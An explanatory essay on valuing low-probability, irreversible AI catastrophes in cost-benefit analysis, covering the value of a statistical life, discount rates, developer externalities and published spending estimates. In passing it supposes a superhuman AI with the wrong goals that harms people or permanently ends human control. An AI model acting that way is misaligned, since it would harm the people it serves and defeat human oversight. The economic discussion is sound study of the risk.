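# Valuing low-probability, irreversible catastrophes in cost-benefit analysis of AI safety

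## How cost-benefit analysis works and what it is asked to do for AI safety

Cost-benefit analysis helps decide whether a measure is worth taking. An analyst lists the measure's effects, puts a monetary value on each gain and loss, and compares the totals. US agencies use it for rules in many areas, including road safety and pollution. President Reagan made it a general test in 1981 with an executive order that told agencies to regulate only where the economic benefits outweigh the costs. US policy has recently relied on it less. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that since January 2025 the Trump administration has directed agencies to repeal or trim rules according to whether a statute requires them, regardless of the benefits and costs. The White House budget office also withdrew its 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis and returned to the 2003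 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2025).

Economists and philosophers have applied cost-benefit analysis to the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills a large part of humanity or permanently ends human control over its future. Steps that might lower this risk, such as longer testing or slower development, have large and fairly certain costs, while their benefit is a small change in the chance of a catastrophe that may never happen. The question became practical on 12 September 2026, when Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX joined the call the same day, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

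### A running example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose four US companies that build the most capable AI models ("frontier developers") agree to delay their next models by a year. The delay costs $1 trillion. Of this, $600 billion falls on 50 million American customers, who go a year without the better models, and $400 billion falls on the developers. In return, the chance of a catastrophe, which here means that everyone dies, drops by 0.1 percentage point, or one in a thousand.

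To put money on that drop, the analyst needs a value of a statistical life (VSL): what a population would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one expected death. Take $10 million, a typical figure in US practice, and a population of 340 million. The gain is then

0.001 × 340 million × $10 million = $3.4 trillion,

or $10,000 for each American. That is before discounting, the practice of marking down gains that arrive later. It also leaves out everybody who lives outside the United States. The delay comes out $2.4 trillion ahead.

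In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a ten-year package of US government spending against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion and assume that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage point over the decade. In such a catastrophe, at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die, so the package reduces each American's risk of death by five ninths of 0.1 point. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which is still well above the cost. Most of these assumptions are unfavorable to the package. Shulman and Thornley consider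 the 0.1-point figure cautious too, though they base it on their own judgment rather than on data.

### The parts of the calculation

The sums of money in such a calculation represent willingness to pay, the most that people would give up to obtain a gain or avoid a loss. In the running example, a customer's loss from delay is what the better model would have been worth to her, minus its price. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points to a less obvious loss. While a developer is racing to build stronger models, it uses much of its computing capacity for research. Some of that capacity could serve customers once the research is finished, and a delay also postpones that date.

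On the benefit side, willingness to pay measures the value of a small change in risk. An American who would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying has not put a price on her life and would presumably refuse $10 million to die for certain. Economists infer such figures mostly from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. Willingness to pay also depends on ability to pay, so a dollar of benefit counts the same for a rich person as for a poor one, though the poor person may need it far more.

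Because the catastrophe may never happen, the analyst works with expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. If all 340 million Americans died, the loss at $10 million each would be $3.4 quadrillion, or roughly a hundred years of US output. One thousandth of that is the $3.4 trillion above. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) applies the same multiplication to a 1% risk of death and finds that avoiding it is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Multiplying huge stakes by small probabilities can thus give ordinary-looking numbers that still justify big sacrifices.

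Shulman and Thornley suggest picturing an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are unsure about. A measure that cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage point prevents a catastrophe in one of every thousand worlds. In the other 999, the catastrophe was never coming or it happens anyway, and the trillion dollars prevents nothing. Someone looking back from one of those worlds will probably call the delay a waste, but expected value is a rule for deciding beforehand, when nobody knows which world we are in.

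The probability used in the calculation is the difference between the risk of catastrophe with the measure and the risk without it. In the running example, doing nothing means that the developers release their models on schedule, safety research continues at its usual pace, and foreign rivals keep working. Rivals would also keep working during the delay, and if they overtook the four American companies that year, the 0.1-point reduction in risk could shrink to zero or become an increase. A 10% risk that the delay cannot reduce adds nothing to the case for delay. Optimal spending on safety likewise depends on how much it reduces the risk. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the danger, its timing and the effect of spending. Optimal spending came to slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third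 of the runs it was zero, because the risk was negligible or because money did little to reduce it.

Even if a measure is better than doing nothing, another may achieve the same benefit at lower cost. In one of Gan's scenarios, a developer moves computing capacity from its customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, without cutting its research on stronger models. The probability of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, no new model is delayed, and customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Those percentages come from assumed risks, so they are not evidence about real developers. But an analyst who compared the one-year delay only with doing nothing would not learn whether such an option was better.

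Almost any large measure hurts somebody, so a rule that allowed only Pareto improvements (changes that make some people better off and nobody worse off) would block nearly everything. In the late 1930s the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test: a change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The delay in the running example passes, even though the average customer gains $10,000 in safety and loses $12,000 in service, which leaves her $2,000 worse off. A levy of about $2,900 on every American would raise the $1 trillion needed to repay customers and developers, and everyone would then be about $7,100 better off than without the delay.

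Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, nobody has to collect that levy. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that the payments are theoretical, although Hicks urged reformers to specify which payments would be appropriate. *CBA Generalized* describes a split among economists that goes back to Kaldor's 1939 article. One camp accepts the test and the cost-benefit analysis built on it. The other holds that economists may endorse only Pareto improvements unless they state their value judgments openly. This objection has some force in the AI case, because the customers and developers are easy to identify, their losses arrive within the year, and hypothetical compensation does little for people who were never paid. The test also makes sense here only if people trade in risks beforehand, since an extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation.

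### Why a developer left to itself spends too little

Even if the delay is worth $3.4 trillion and costs $1 trillion, developers may not adopt it unprompted because of an externality, a gain or loss that falls on people who are not party to a transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. Buyers who learn about bad brakes will pay less for the car, so the company has a commercial reason to protect them. Pedestrians are also at risk, but they can't put the same pressure on the company because they aren't buying the car. Lawsuits and regulation can make the company take account of them, but a lawsuit is impossible if a catastrophe leaves no plaintiff to bring it or no court to hear it.

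To show the size of the gap with more invented figures, suppose that each of the four developers is worth $1 trillion to its owners and employs 5,000 people. A catastrophe would destroy the company, so cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage point is worth $1 billion to the owners. It is worth another $50 million to the staff, at $10,000 each. The delay costs that developer $100 billion. A company that weighed only its own stake would rationally reject the delay, and the country would lose a net $2.4 trillion in expected value. Coordination among the four companies would change little, because together they would gain about $4 billion and lose $400 billion. Askell and colleagues caution that a developer that cares only about profit is a worst case for analysis and a poor description of the people who run these companies. Even so, conscience or regulation would have to make up a gap of about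 $99 billion per developer.

Catastrophic AI differs from the textbook case of a polluting factory in one respect. The factory's owner can live upwind of the smoke, whereas in the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe harms all the competitors alike. Self-preservation therefore restrains them somewhat, but it can't fully replace regulation, because each competitor counts only its own share of the harm its speed creates and still has rivals to beat.

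A second paper by Gan, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), tries to separate the pressure to win a commercial prize from the pressure that arises because each developer ignores the harm it may cause the others. Its model has three developers and covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing developers get through this period in 18 months, but they would take 69 under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff. When Gan sets the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 75%, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra risk from racing, averaged over the two orders in which the pressures can be removed. At 25%, it accounts for 44%, and the ignored harm to other developers accounts for the larger part. Which pressure matters more therefore depends on a probability that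 nobody knows. Nor is 69 months the ideal duration for society, because the joint payoff includes only what the developers stand to lose and leaves out losses to customers and the rest of humanity.

The same logic holds between countries. If the United States pays for safety research, other countries benefit from the lower risk without paying. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that if the United States restrains its own developers, countries more eager for the economic gains may press ahead and undo part of the benefit.

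### What makes an AI catastrophe hard to value

The arithmetic of the running example would be routine for a new guardrail standard. An AI catastrophe is harder to value because its probability is low or disputed, it is irreversible, many of the losses fall on people not yet born, and there are no past cases to count.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over a century, and a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment at 5%. According to Chevalier, some experts put the chance of extinction from AI as low as the risk from asteroids. The effect of a particular safety measure is even harder to estimate, and the calculated benefit is proportional to it. If the effect in the running example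 were 0.01 percentage points instead of 0.1, the gain would fall to $340 billion, about a third of the cost. At 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider the better estimate for their own package, the gain would be $17 trillion. Few people could say confidently which of these figures is closest for a one-year delay.

Analysts can estimate the risk of road deaths by counting them, since about 41,000 Americans die in crashes every year. For asteroids, astronomers track individual objects and calculate their paths, and Chevalier reports odds of roughly one in 700,000 a year for an impact that might collapse civilization. No AI catastrophe of the kind at issue has ever happened. Shulman and Thornley think that near-misses, statistical models and trends in the technology can substitute for a historical frequency, and that a rough estimate is enough when the risk only has to exceed some low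 value. Chevalier is more worried about the politics, and doubts that the public can judge whether a government spends enough when the probability of disaster is itself a matter of opinion.

If the delay proves pointless, the country has lost $1 trillion but can drop the policy the next year, whereas an irreversible catastrophe would leave nobody able to correct the mistake of going ahead. The simple sum leaves out this difference. It assigns the same value, $3.4 trillion, to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everyone as to the certain loss of 340,000 people, after which the country would recover and learn.

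The $3.4 trillion includes nothing for the future generations that extinction would prevent, because willingness to pay can come only from people who exist. How much to add for them is a moral question as much as an economic one, and the amount could exceed everything else in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley warn that a government that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would have to impose extreme costs on its present citizens for minuscule cuts in risk, which voters would not accept. They therefore base their case on the benefits to people alive today. Jones likewise finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios he considers without giving future generations any weight.

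## Putting a value on the lives of people alive today

The benefit of the delay in the running example is proportional to the VSL. At the $10 million assumed so far, the benefit easily exceeds the cost, and the delay would break even at just under $3 million. So it matters where the $10 million comes from, and whether a number that economists developed for workplace and road risks is still meaningful when the risk is the death of everyone.

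### How economists arrive at the figure

One method infers the value of a statistical life (VSL) from choices people already make about risk. Suppose that roofers face a risk of dying at work that is 1 in 10,000 a year higher than that of otherwise similar workers, and that they earn $1,000 a year more. For 10,000 roofers, that adds up to $10 million in extra pay and one extra expected death a year, so the VSL is $10 million. The hard part is separating the pay for danger from the pay for skill, dirt or bad hours. Purchases of bike helmets, smoke alarms and airbags give similar evidence.

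The other method is to survey people about how much they would pay to reduce their risk of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gives the example of 100,000 people who are each asked what they would pay to reduce their own risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. That reduction would prevent one death in the group on average. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million in total for one statistical life. According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies rely mainly on wage studies, while European agencies tend to prefer surveys.

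Both methods have weaknesses. People who choose dangerous jobs may mind danger less than other people do, or may misjudge it, and people who answer surveys don't have to pay the amounts they state. The estimates also depend on income, because richer people can pay more for safety. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that analysts show separately how gains and losses are distributed across the population.

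US agencies use different figures. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because it adjusts for inflation and real income growth. The EPA has used about $11.7 million. In January 2026 it stopped applying that value to fine-particle and ozone pollution, and it now considers only what pollution standards cost companies, as The Daily Beast reported in *Trump Goon Issues Jaw Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The research institute Resources for the Future objected in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. The 2003 White House guidance, which is in force again, sets no number. It cites academic estimates of $1 million to $10 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By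 Regulations*.

The delay in the running example is worth $4.8 trillion if each life is valued at $14.2 million, but only $340 billion at $1 million a life, which is too little to pass the cost-benefit test. Every agency figure mentioned here is well above the break-even point of $3 million, so the choice between them changes the size of the surplus but not whether the delay passes.

A less generous method values years of life instead of lives. Shulman and Thornley use it as a check on their $400 billion package. At $100,000 for each year of life in good health, the benefit falls from $646 billion to $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. Health economists in the United States often cite a threshold of $50,000, which would halve the benefit and leave it below the cost on these cautious assumptions. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no particular justification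 and hasn't been updated for inflation since the mid-1990s. The delay in the running example saves about 15 million expected years of life, worth $1.5 trillion at $100,000 a year and $750 billion at $50,000.

### What the catastrophe package shows about AI

Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion estimate is deliberately low. With the Department of Transportation's main VSL for 2021 ($11.8 million), a 3% discount rate and their best guess of a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefit is about $8 trillion, 20 times the cost. They also calculate that about 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today. If a government counted only the benefits to those Americans, the package would still be worth $517 billion on the cautious assumptions behind the $646 billion estimate.

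Shulman and Thornley's itemized costs add up to about $320 billion, but at most $10 billion of that is for AI safety and governance. Most of it is for defenses against pandemics. The 0.1-point cut in risk comes from the full package. Some of the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks on the scale of Covid-19, so a skeptic about AI could accept the whole calculation and still refuse to fund the AI part.

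On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion of spending on AI breaks even if it lowers the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. That is a low bar for a research budget. A trillion-dollar delay would have to reduce the risk by about a hundred times as much, and Shulman and Thornley say that a measure costing $1 trillion for a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone. The running example gives the opposite result because it uses a higher VSL, doesn't discount, and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone instead of five ninths of the population.

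### Jones's model of the best level of spending

Jones asks how much a country should spend on lowering the risk from AI. He starts with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those at risk and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP by staying at home and closing businesses. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones concedes that nobody showed 4% was the right amount to lose to Covid, so he builds a model to find the best amount for AI.

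In the model, a typical person divides her income between consumption and safety spending. At the end of a period of about ten years, everybody either dies or lives on. More spending makes death less likely but leaves less to enjoy in the meantime. The best choice is the point at which one more dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as one more dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

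s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. "Risk" is the probability of extinction that remains at that level of spending. "Value of life" is the VSL divided by a year's consumption. With a VSL of $10 million and average US consumption of $56,000 a year, an American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of her consumption.

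For a first rough answer, Jones takes an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

He then replaces the guess about effectiveness with a curve relating spending to risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% without any spending, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, a second year's GDP would eliminate half of what remained of that part, and so on. The best level of spending in this version is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

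| | Rough calculation | Full model, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 0.01 | 0.275 |
| Risk | 1% | 0.67% |
| Value of life, in years of consumption | 180 | about 100 |
| Best spending, share of GDP | 1.8% | 15.8% |

The value of life is lower in the full model because people are ten years older when the danger comes, and because each dollar matters more to someone who has already given up a sixth of her income. The risk is also lower, so the increase from 1.8% to 15.8% comes entirely from effectiveness, which is 27 times higher than in the rough calculation.

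The optimal share depends on the assumptions. Halving either the initial risk or the VSL lowers optimal spending to 8.3% of GDP. Optimal spending is 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk can be removed, and 10.2% a year if the dangerous period lasts 20 years. Jones's average of slightly more than 8% comes from 10 million simulations in which he varied the risk from 0% to 2% and the VSL from $5 million to $15 million. Optimal spending was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them.

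In a third of the simulations, the best spending was zero because even the first dollar bought less than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar returns about three dollars' worth of safety in his baseline. It would return 60 cents if safety work were a fifth as effective, or 30 cents if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. In either case, the best budget would be zero, even though everyone's lives are at stake.

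Between the January and March 2025 versions of the paper, Jones kept the same headline figures but softened the claim that spending at least 1.8% of GDP was "likely optimal" to "could be optimal". The abstract of Jones's book chapter, published later that year, keeps the March conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

However, the model's results don't fit Jones's own valuation of life. GDP per head is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years costs each American about $134,000. In return, her risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model's optimal policy therefore costs about four times what it gains. It also costs more than the $100,000 she would pay, on Jones's figures, to remove the whole 1% risk.

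The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, but the equations treat ten years of safety spending as if people gave up that share of their income for only one year. This overstates the benefit relative to the cost by a factor of ten. If both are measured in years, the first dollar of spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents instead of three dollars, and the optimal amount to spend is zero. Most of the 10 million simulations would then also give an optimum of zero. The rough calculation has the same problem, because its 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 per person, to be spent once and not every year for a decade.

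Correcting the units removes much of the support for the claim that spending 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. It does not affect the simpler point that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. With everything else at Jones's baseline, some spending is worthwhile once the risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%, and at a risk of 5% the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. The recommended amount therefore depends far more on the size of the risk than the published results suggest.

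### The guess about effectiveness

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of spending improves safety. Jones marks the effectiveness figure of 0.01 with a question mark and says only that it seems plausible. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (2025), his slides for a conference session on Jones's paper, the economist Danial Lashkari put two question marks over the figure.

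Authors may disagree widely about how much spending lowers the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of US output, about $29 trillion, lowers it by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion lowers it by 0.1 points. Per dollar, their package is roughly 20 times as effective as the first and most productive dollars in Jones's model. Part of the gap may be real, since their package also covers pandemics and nuclear war, where there are known things to buy, such as better protective equipment. But neither figure comes from data. The running example assumes an effectiveness per dollar between these two. If the delay were only as effective per dollar as Jones's first dollars, it would cut the risk by 0.012 points and be worth about $400 billion, so the country should not pay $1 trillion for it.

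Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. In Jones's model, the safety budget is an extra expense that doesn't change when AI arrives or makes people richer. Many real proposals, including the delay in the running example, work by changing how fast or in what way companies develop AI. Their cost consists mostly of forgone benefits from AI, which a budget figure doesn't capture. It is also hard to see what a safety program of 15.8% of GDP would buy after the first few percent. Lashkari puts all US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP, and spending on climate change at roughly the same level, so the program would be many times larger than the industry it was supposed to make safe.

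The size of the risk is also disputed. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superhuman AI with the wrong goals will harm people, without asking whether it would have reasons to help them.

### Why some estimates reach most of the world's consumption

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much larger numbers than Jones. They calculate what share of consumption a benevolent planner, deciding for all of humanity, would give up every year forever to be certain that a powerful AI is safe. The planner would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. In a far more optimistic case, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and another 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would still give up at least 10% in every setting they consider, and 25% in the setting that produced the 87.5%.

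These figures come from the version of their model that Growiec and Prettner consider cautious, in which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. If each doubling adds less than the one before, which better fits most of the evidence on risk aversion, the planner would give up almost everything.

Most of this result comes from the ordinary value of life rather than from the 30% annual consumption growth that safe AI brings in this scenario. With growth of 5%, the planner would still pay 71%. At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 10% risk of death is worth $1 million to each American. If she borrowed that amount at 3% and paid only the interest, it would cost her $30,000 a year forever, more than half of average consumption.

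So Growiec and Prettner's results should not count as a second, independent finding that AI safety deserves a huge budget. They show what a high value of life implies when the risk is large. Their planner also looks infinitely far ahead, so the calculation is not limited to people alive today. The shares are the most it would be worth paying for complete safety, which no one can provide. How much a government should spend depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

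### Stretching the VSL from small risks to large ones

The studies behind the VSL typically deal with changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, and their results can't be scaled up to near-certain death. A 40-year-old American with 40 years left and average consumption will consume about $2.2 million over the rest of her life. Multiplying the VSL by the risk gives a price of $100,000 for removing a 1% risk of death, which she could pay, though with difficulty. For a 10% risk, the price is $1 million, almost half of her remaining consumption. At 22% it reaches the full $2.2 million, and for larger risks it exceeds what she could ever pay.

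The amount people would pay to avoid a risk must therefore level off as the risk grows. We could instead ask how much someone would have to receive to accept the risk. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the two amounts should be close. For a large risk they diverge, because wealth limits what someone can pay but not what she can demand, and most people would not accept certain death for any sum.

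Whether to value AI safety by what people would pay for it or by what they would accept to go without it depends on who has which rights. If developers are entitled to build what they like, the public has to buy safety from them, and the value of safety is capped by what the public can afford. If people are entitled not to have their lives put at risk, developers would have to buy their consent, and for a high enough risk no payment would be sufficient. US practice is mostly to measure what people would pay. The choice of measure makes little difference for a 0.1-percentage-point change in risk, but it matters a great deal if the danger is as high as some researchers believe and a measure would remove most of it.

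The running example extrapolates only modestly from VSL studies. Its risk reduction of 1 in 1,000 is ten times larger than the changes those studies usually cover, and the resulting $10,000 is less than a fifth of a year's average consumption. The $3.4 quadrillion for the loss of all American lives, however, is about a hundred years of national output, which no population could pay. That figure is useful only as a step in calculating the price of a small change in risk.

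The VSL also covers only death. An AI catastrophe, as defined at the outset, could leave everyone alive but permanently without control over their future. Lashkari mentions mass unemployment and a lasting concentration of economic and political power as disasters that need not kill anyone. In a calculation based only on the VSL, preventing such an outcome would be worth zero.

### One death for everyone or many separate deaths

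Economists derive the value of a statistical life (VSL) from choices such as a roofer's decision to accept extra pay for a dangerous job. The roofer knows that if she dies in a fall, her children, her friends and her town will still be there. The VSL therefore measures the value of avoiding a death that others survive, whereas extinction would kill them too.

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) work out when the difference between individual death and human extinction matters. In their model, each person may die on her own in any year, and humanity may die out in any year. Someone who cares only about her own consumption treats the two risks alike, since she dies either way. Someone who cares about her descendants treats them differently, because having children who live on and enjoy what she leaves them is, in a sense, insurance against her own death but not against extinction.

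Suppose the annual chance of dying is 1% from causes other than extinction and 0.1% from extinction. A selfish person discounts the future by about 1.1% a year, her total chance of dying. A family whose births exactly replace its deaths discounts by only 0.1%, because only extinction would end it. If the risk of extinction doubles, the selfish person's rate rises to about 1.2% and she hardly changes her plans, while the family's rate doubles to 0.2%.

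This suggests that the VSL undervalues protection against extinction, even without counting future people for their own sake. Parents would presumably pay for their children's survival on top of what they would pay for their own. Shulman and Thornley add that the manner of death may matter. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents, because dying of cancer is usually worse, and the same could be said of dying in a famine after a nuclear war.

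The VSL could also overstate the loss from extinction in one respect. If people's willingness to pay for safety includes a wish to spare their families grief, the VSL counts a loss that extinction would not cause, since no one would survive to grieve. This seems unlikely to outweigh the loss of the families themselves, but wage studies cannot settle the matter because they only measure how much extra pay workers require to accept risks to their own lives. The adjustment to the VSL is therefore probably upward, but its size is unknown.

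The paper's title refers to the possibility that greater awareness of extinction risk weakens the motive to prevent extinction. People who come to believe the risk is serious have less reason to invest in any distant future, including by paying now to prevent a later extinction. This is a result about how people would behave, and it doesn't show that prevention is worth less.

### Several catastrophes at once

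So far each calculation has compared one measure, or one package, with its cost. A government also has to consider pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that the rule of funding every measure whose benefit exceeds its cost fails when the measures are large enough to change how rich the whole society is.

Martin and Pindyck's smallest example has two dates, today and later, and a society that consumes 1 unit at each. Two disasters will happen between the two dates unless the society prevents them, and each would cut later consumption in half. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption at both dates. They measure welfare as minus the sum of 1/consumption at the two dates, so a loss lowers welfare more when people are already poor. Numbers closer to zero are better.

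| Disasters prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each measure passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because the society would pay up to 40% of its consumption to prevent one disaster while the other remained a threat, and the measure costs 35%. But it would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. Once it has paid for the first measure, the second is worth only a third of its remaining consumption, which is less than the 35% it costs. The best policy is to prevent either one of the disasters and accept the risk of the other.

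Choosing measures one at a time, starting with the most valuable, can also go wrong. In an example with three disasters, preventing the first is worth 50% of consumption and costs a third of it, while preventing either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A government that could prevent only one should choose the first. Preventing all three would be better still, but the best choice is to prevent only the second and third, because paying to prevent the first makes the other two hard to afford.

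Whether a government can judge a policy on its own depends on the size of the sacrifice. The delay in the running example costs about 3.5% of one year's US output, so a government could judge it alone without going far wrong. But a planner who promised Growiec and Prettner's 87.5% for safe AI could not make similar promises about pandemics and nuclear war, because the promises together would exceed everything the world consumes. Even a program costing 8% of GDP a year would have to compete with other large programs for the same money.

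The disasters in these examples make people poorer but leave them alive. The risk of such a disaster, such as a climate disaster, makes preventing a second loss more valuable, because poorer people would feel that loss more. A deadly risk has the opposite effect. If a pandemic might kill people anyway, saving them from AI becomes slightly less valuable, because they can expect to live fewer years. Jones notes that other deadly risks would enter his model as a reason to discount the future more, and that they make little difference as long as they are small.

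## Counting people who are not yet born

In the running example, the whole $3.4 trillion benefit goes to Americans alive today. To include benefits to later generations, an analyst has to decide how much weight to give gains that come later, and whether it is a loss if people who could have lived never exist. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the other, though debates about the long-term future often treat them as the same question.

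Someone may think that well-being in 2226 matters as much as well-being today, and also that never coming into existence harms nobody. She would pay a lot to leave a good climate to the people of 2226, but nothing extra to ensure that anyone is alive then. Someone else may count human extinction as the loss of every later life, but discount later lives by 3% a year. At that rate, a benefit that recurs every year forever is worth about 33 times its annual amount, and nearly all of that value comes from the first two centuries. She would therefore value preventing extinction about the same whether humanity could otherwise last a thousand years or a billion.

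### What a later dollar is worth today

Economists usually derive a society's discount rate from a formula that goes back to the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + η × g

Here r is the yearly discount rate for money, and g is yearly growth in consumption per person. The term δ (delta) is the discount applied to well-being only because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference. The term η (eta) describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. For someone with twice the income, a dollar does half as much good if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

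If δ is zero, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the discount rate is 2%. People a century from now would be about seven times as rich as we are, so an extra dollar would do them about a seventh as much good. A gain of $1 trillion in 100 years would then be worth $138 billion today, even though people's well-being counts equally whenever they live. At a discount rate of 3% the same gain would be worth $52 billion, and at 7% about $1.2 billion.

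The best-known dispute over these terms concerned climate change. In his 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, η at 1 and growth at about 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. He saw no ethical reason to value people less because they live later. The economist William Nordhaus replied that the rate should match the returns people earn on investments. He set δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and growth at about 2%, which gives a rate of 5.5%. The $1 trillion is worth about $250 billion at Stern's rate and less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's. This gap largely explains why Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions while Nordhaus preferred to tighten policy gradually.

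Nordhaus argued that if ordinary investments return 5.5%, a climate project that returns 2% leaves our descendants poorer than those investments would. He also imagined a flaw in the climate system that would destroy 0.1% of consumption every year from 2200 onward. On Stern's assumptions, people today should give up 56% of a year's consumption to remove it, which seems far too much. A defender of Stern can reply that market returns reflect how impatient people are about their own lives, which is poor evidence of how much they should care about other people's. In experiments, the average person discounts by about 33% a year, according to a meta-analysis that Growiec and Prettner cite. At that rate, $1 trillion in a century is worth about 40 cents today.

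The argument from alternatives is much weaker for extinction. A well-invested fund can at least partly make up for a damaged climate, but it can't make up for extinction because nobody would be left to spend it.

Discounting can also change whether the delay in the running example is worth its cost. At a 7% discount rate, the delay's benefit falls below its $1 trillion cost if the catastrophe would come more than 18 years from now. The limit is 41 years at 3% and 62 years at 2%. These limits are too strict because they hold the VSL at $10 million. The η × g part of the Ramsey rule discounts future dollars because people will be richer, but death is no smaller a loss to a richer person. If the VSL rises with incomes at the rate η × g, the two effects cancel and future lives are discounted only at δ.

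The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about the right discount rate is also a reason to use rates that fall over time. Suppose that 1% and 7% are equally likely to be right. To find the expected present value of $1 trillion in 100 years, the analyst should average the present values at the two rates, $370 billion and $1.2 billion. The result is about $185 billion, equivalent to discounting at 1.7%, whereas discounting at the average rate of 4% would give $20 billion. Over ten years the same method gives an effective rate of 3.5%, and over very long periods the rate approaches 1%, because the 7% case adds almost nothing to the average. In 2003 the British Treasury adopted a schedule that starts at 3.5% and falls to 1% for effects more than 300 years away.

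### The rates US agencies use

Circular A-4, the White House guidance on regulatory analysis, has told agencies since 2003 to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The 3% rate reflects how people trade present against future consumption, and the 7% rate reflects the return on private investment. The 2003 version also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower but still positive rate when a rule affects future generations.

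In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both rates with a single default of 2%, which declined to 1.1% for the distant future. The revised Circular A-4 also explained when agencies could count effects outside the United States, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. Agencies had to use the new version for proposed rules from March 2024. Some agencies already discounted at 2%. *Cost-effectiveness of climate regulations depends on non-climate benefits* (Loris, Rossetti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2024 rule on greenhouse gases from power plants.

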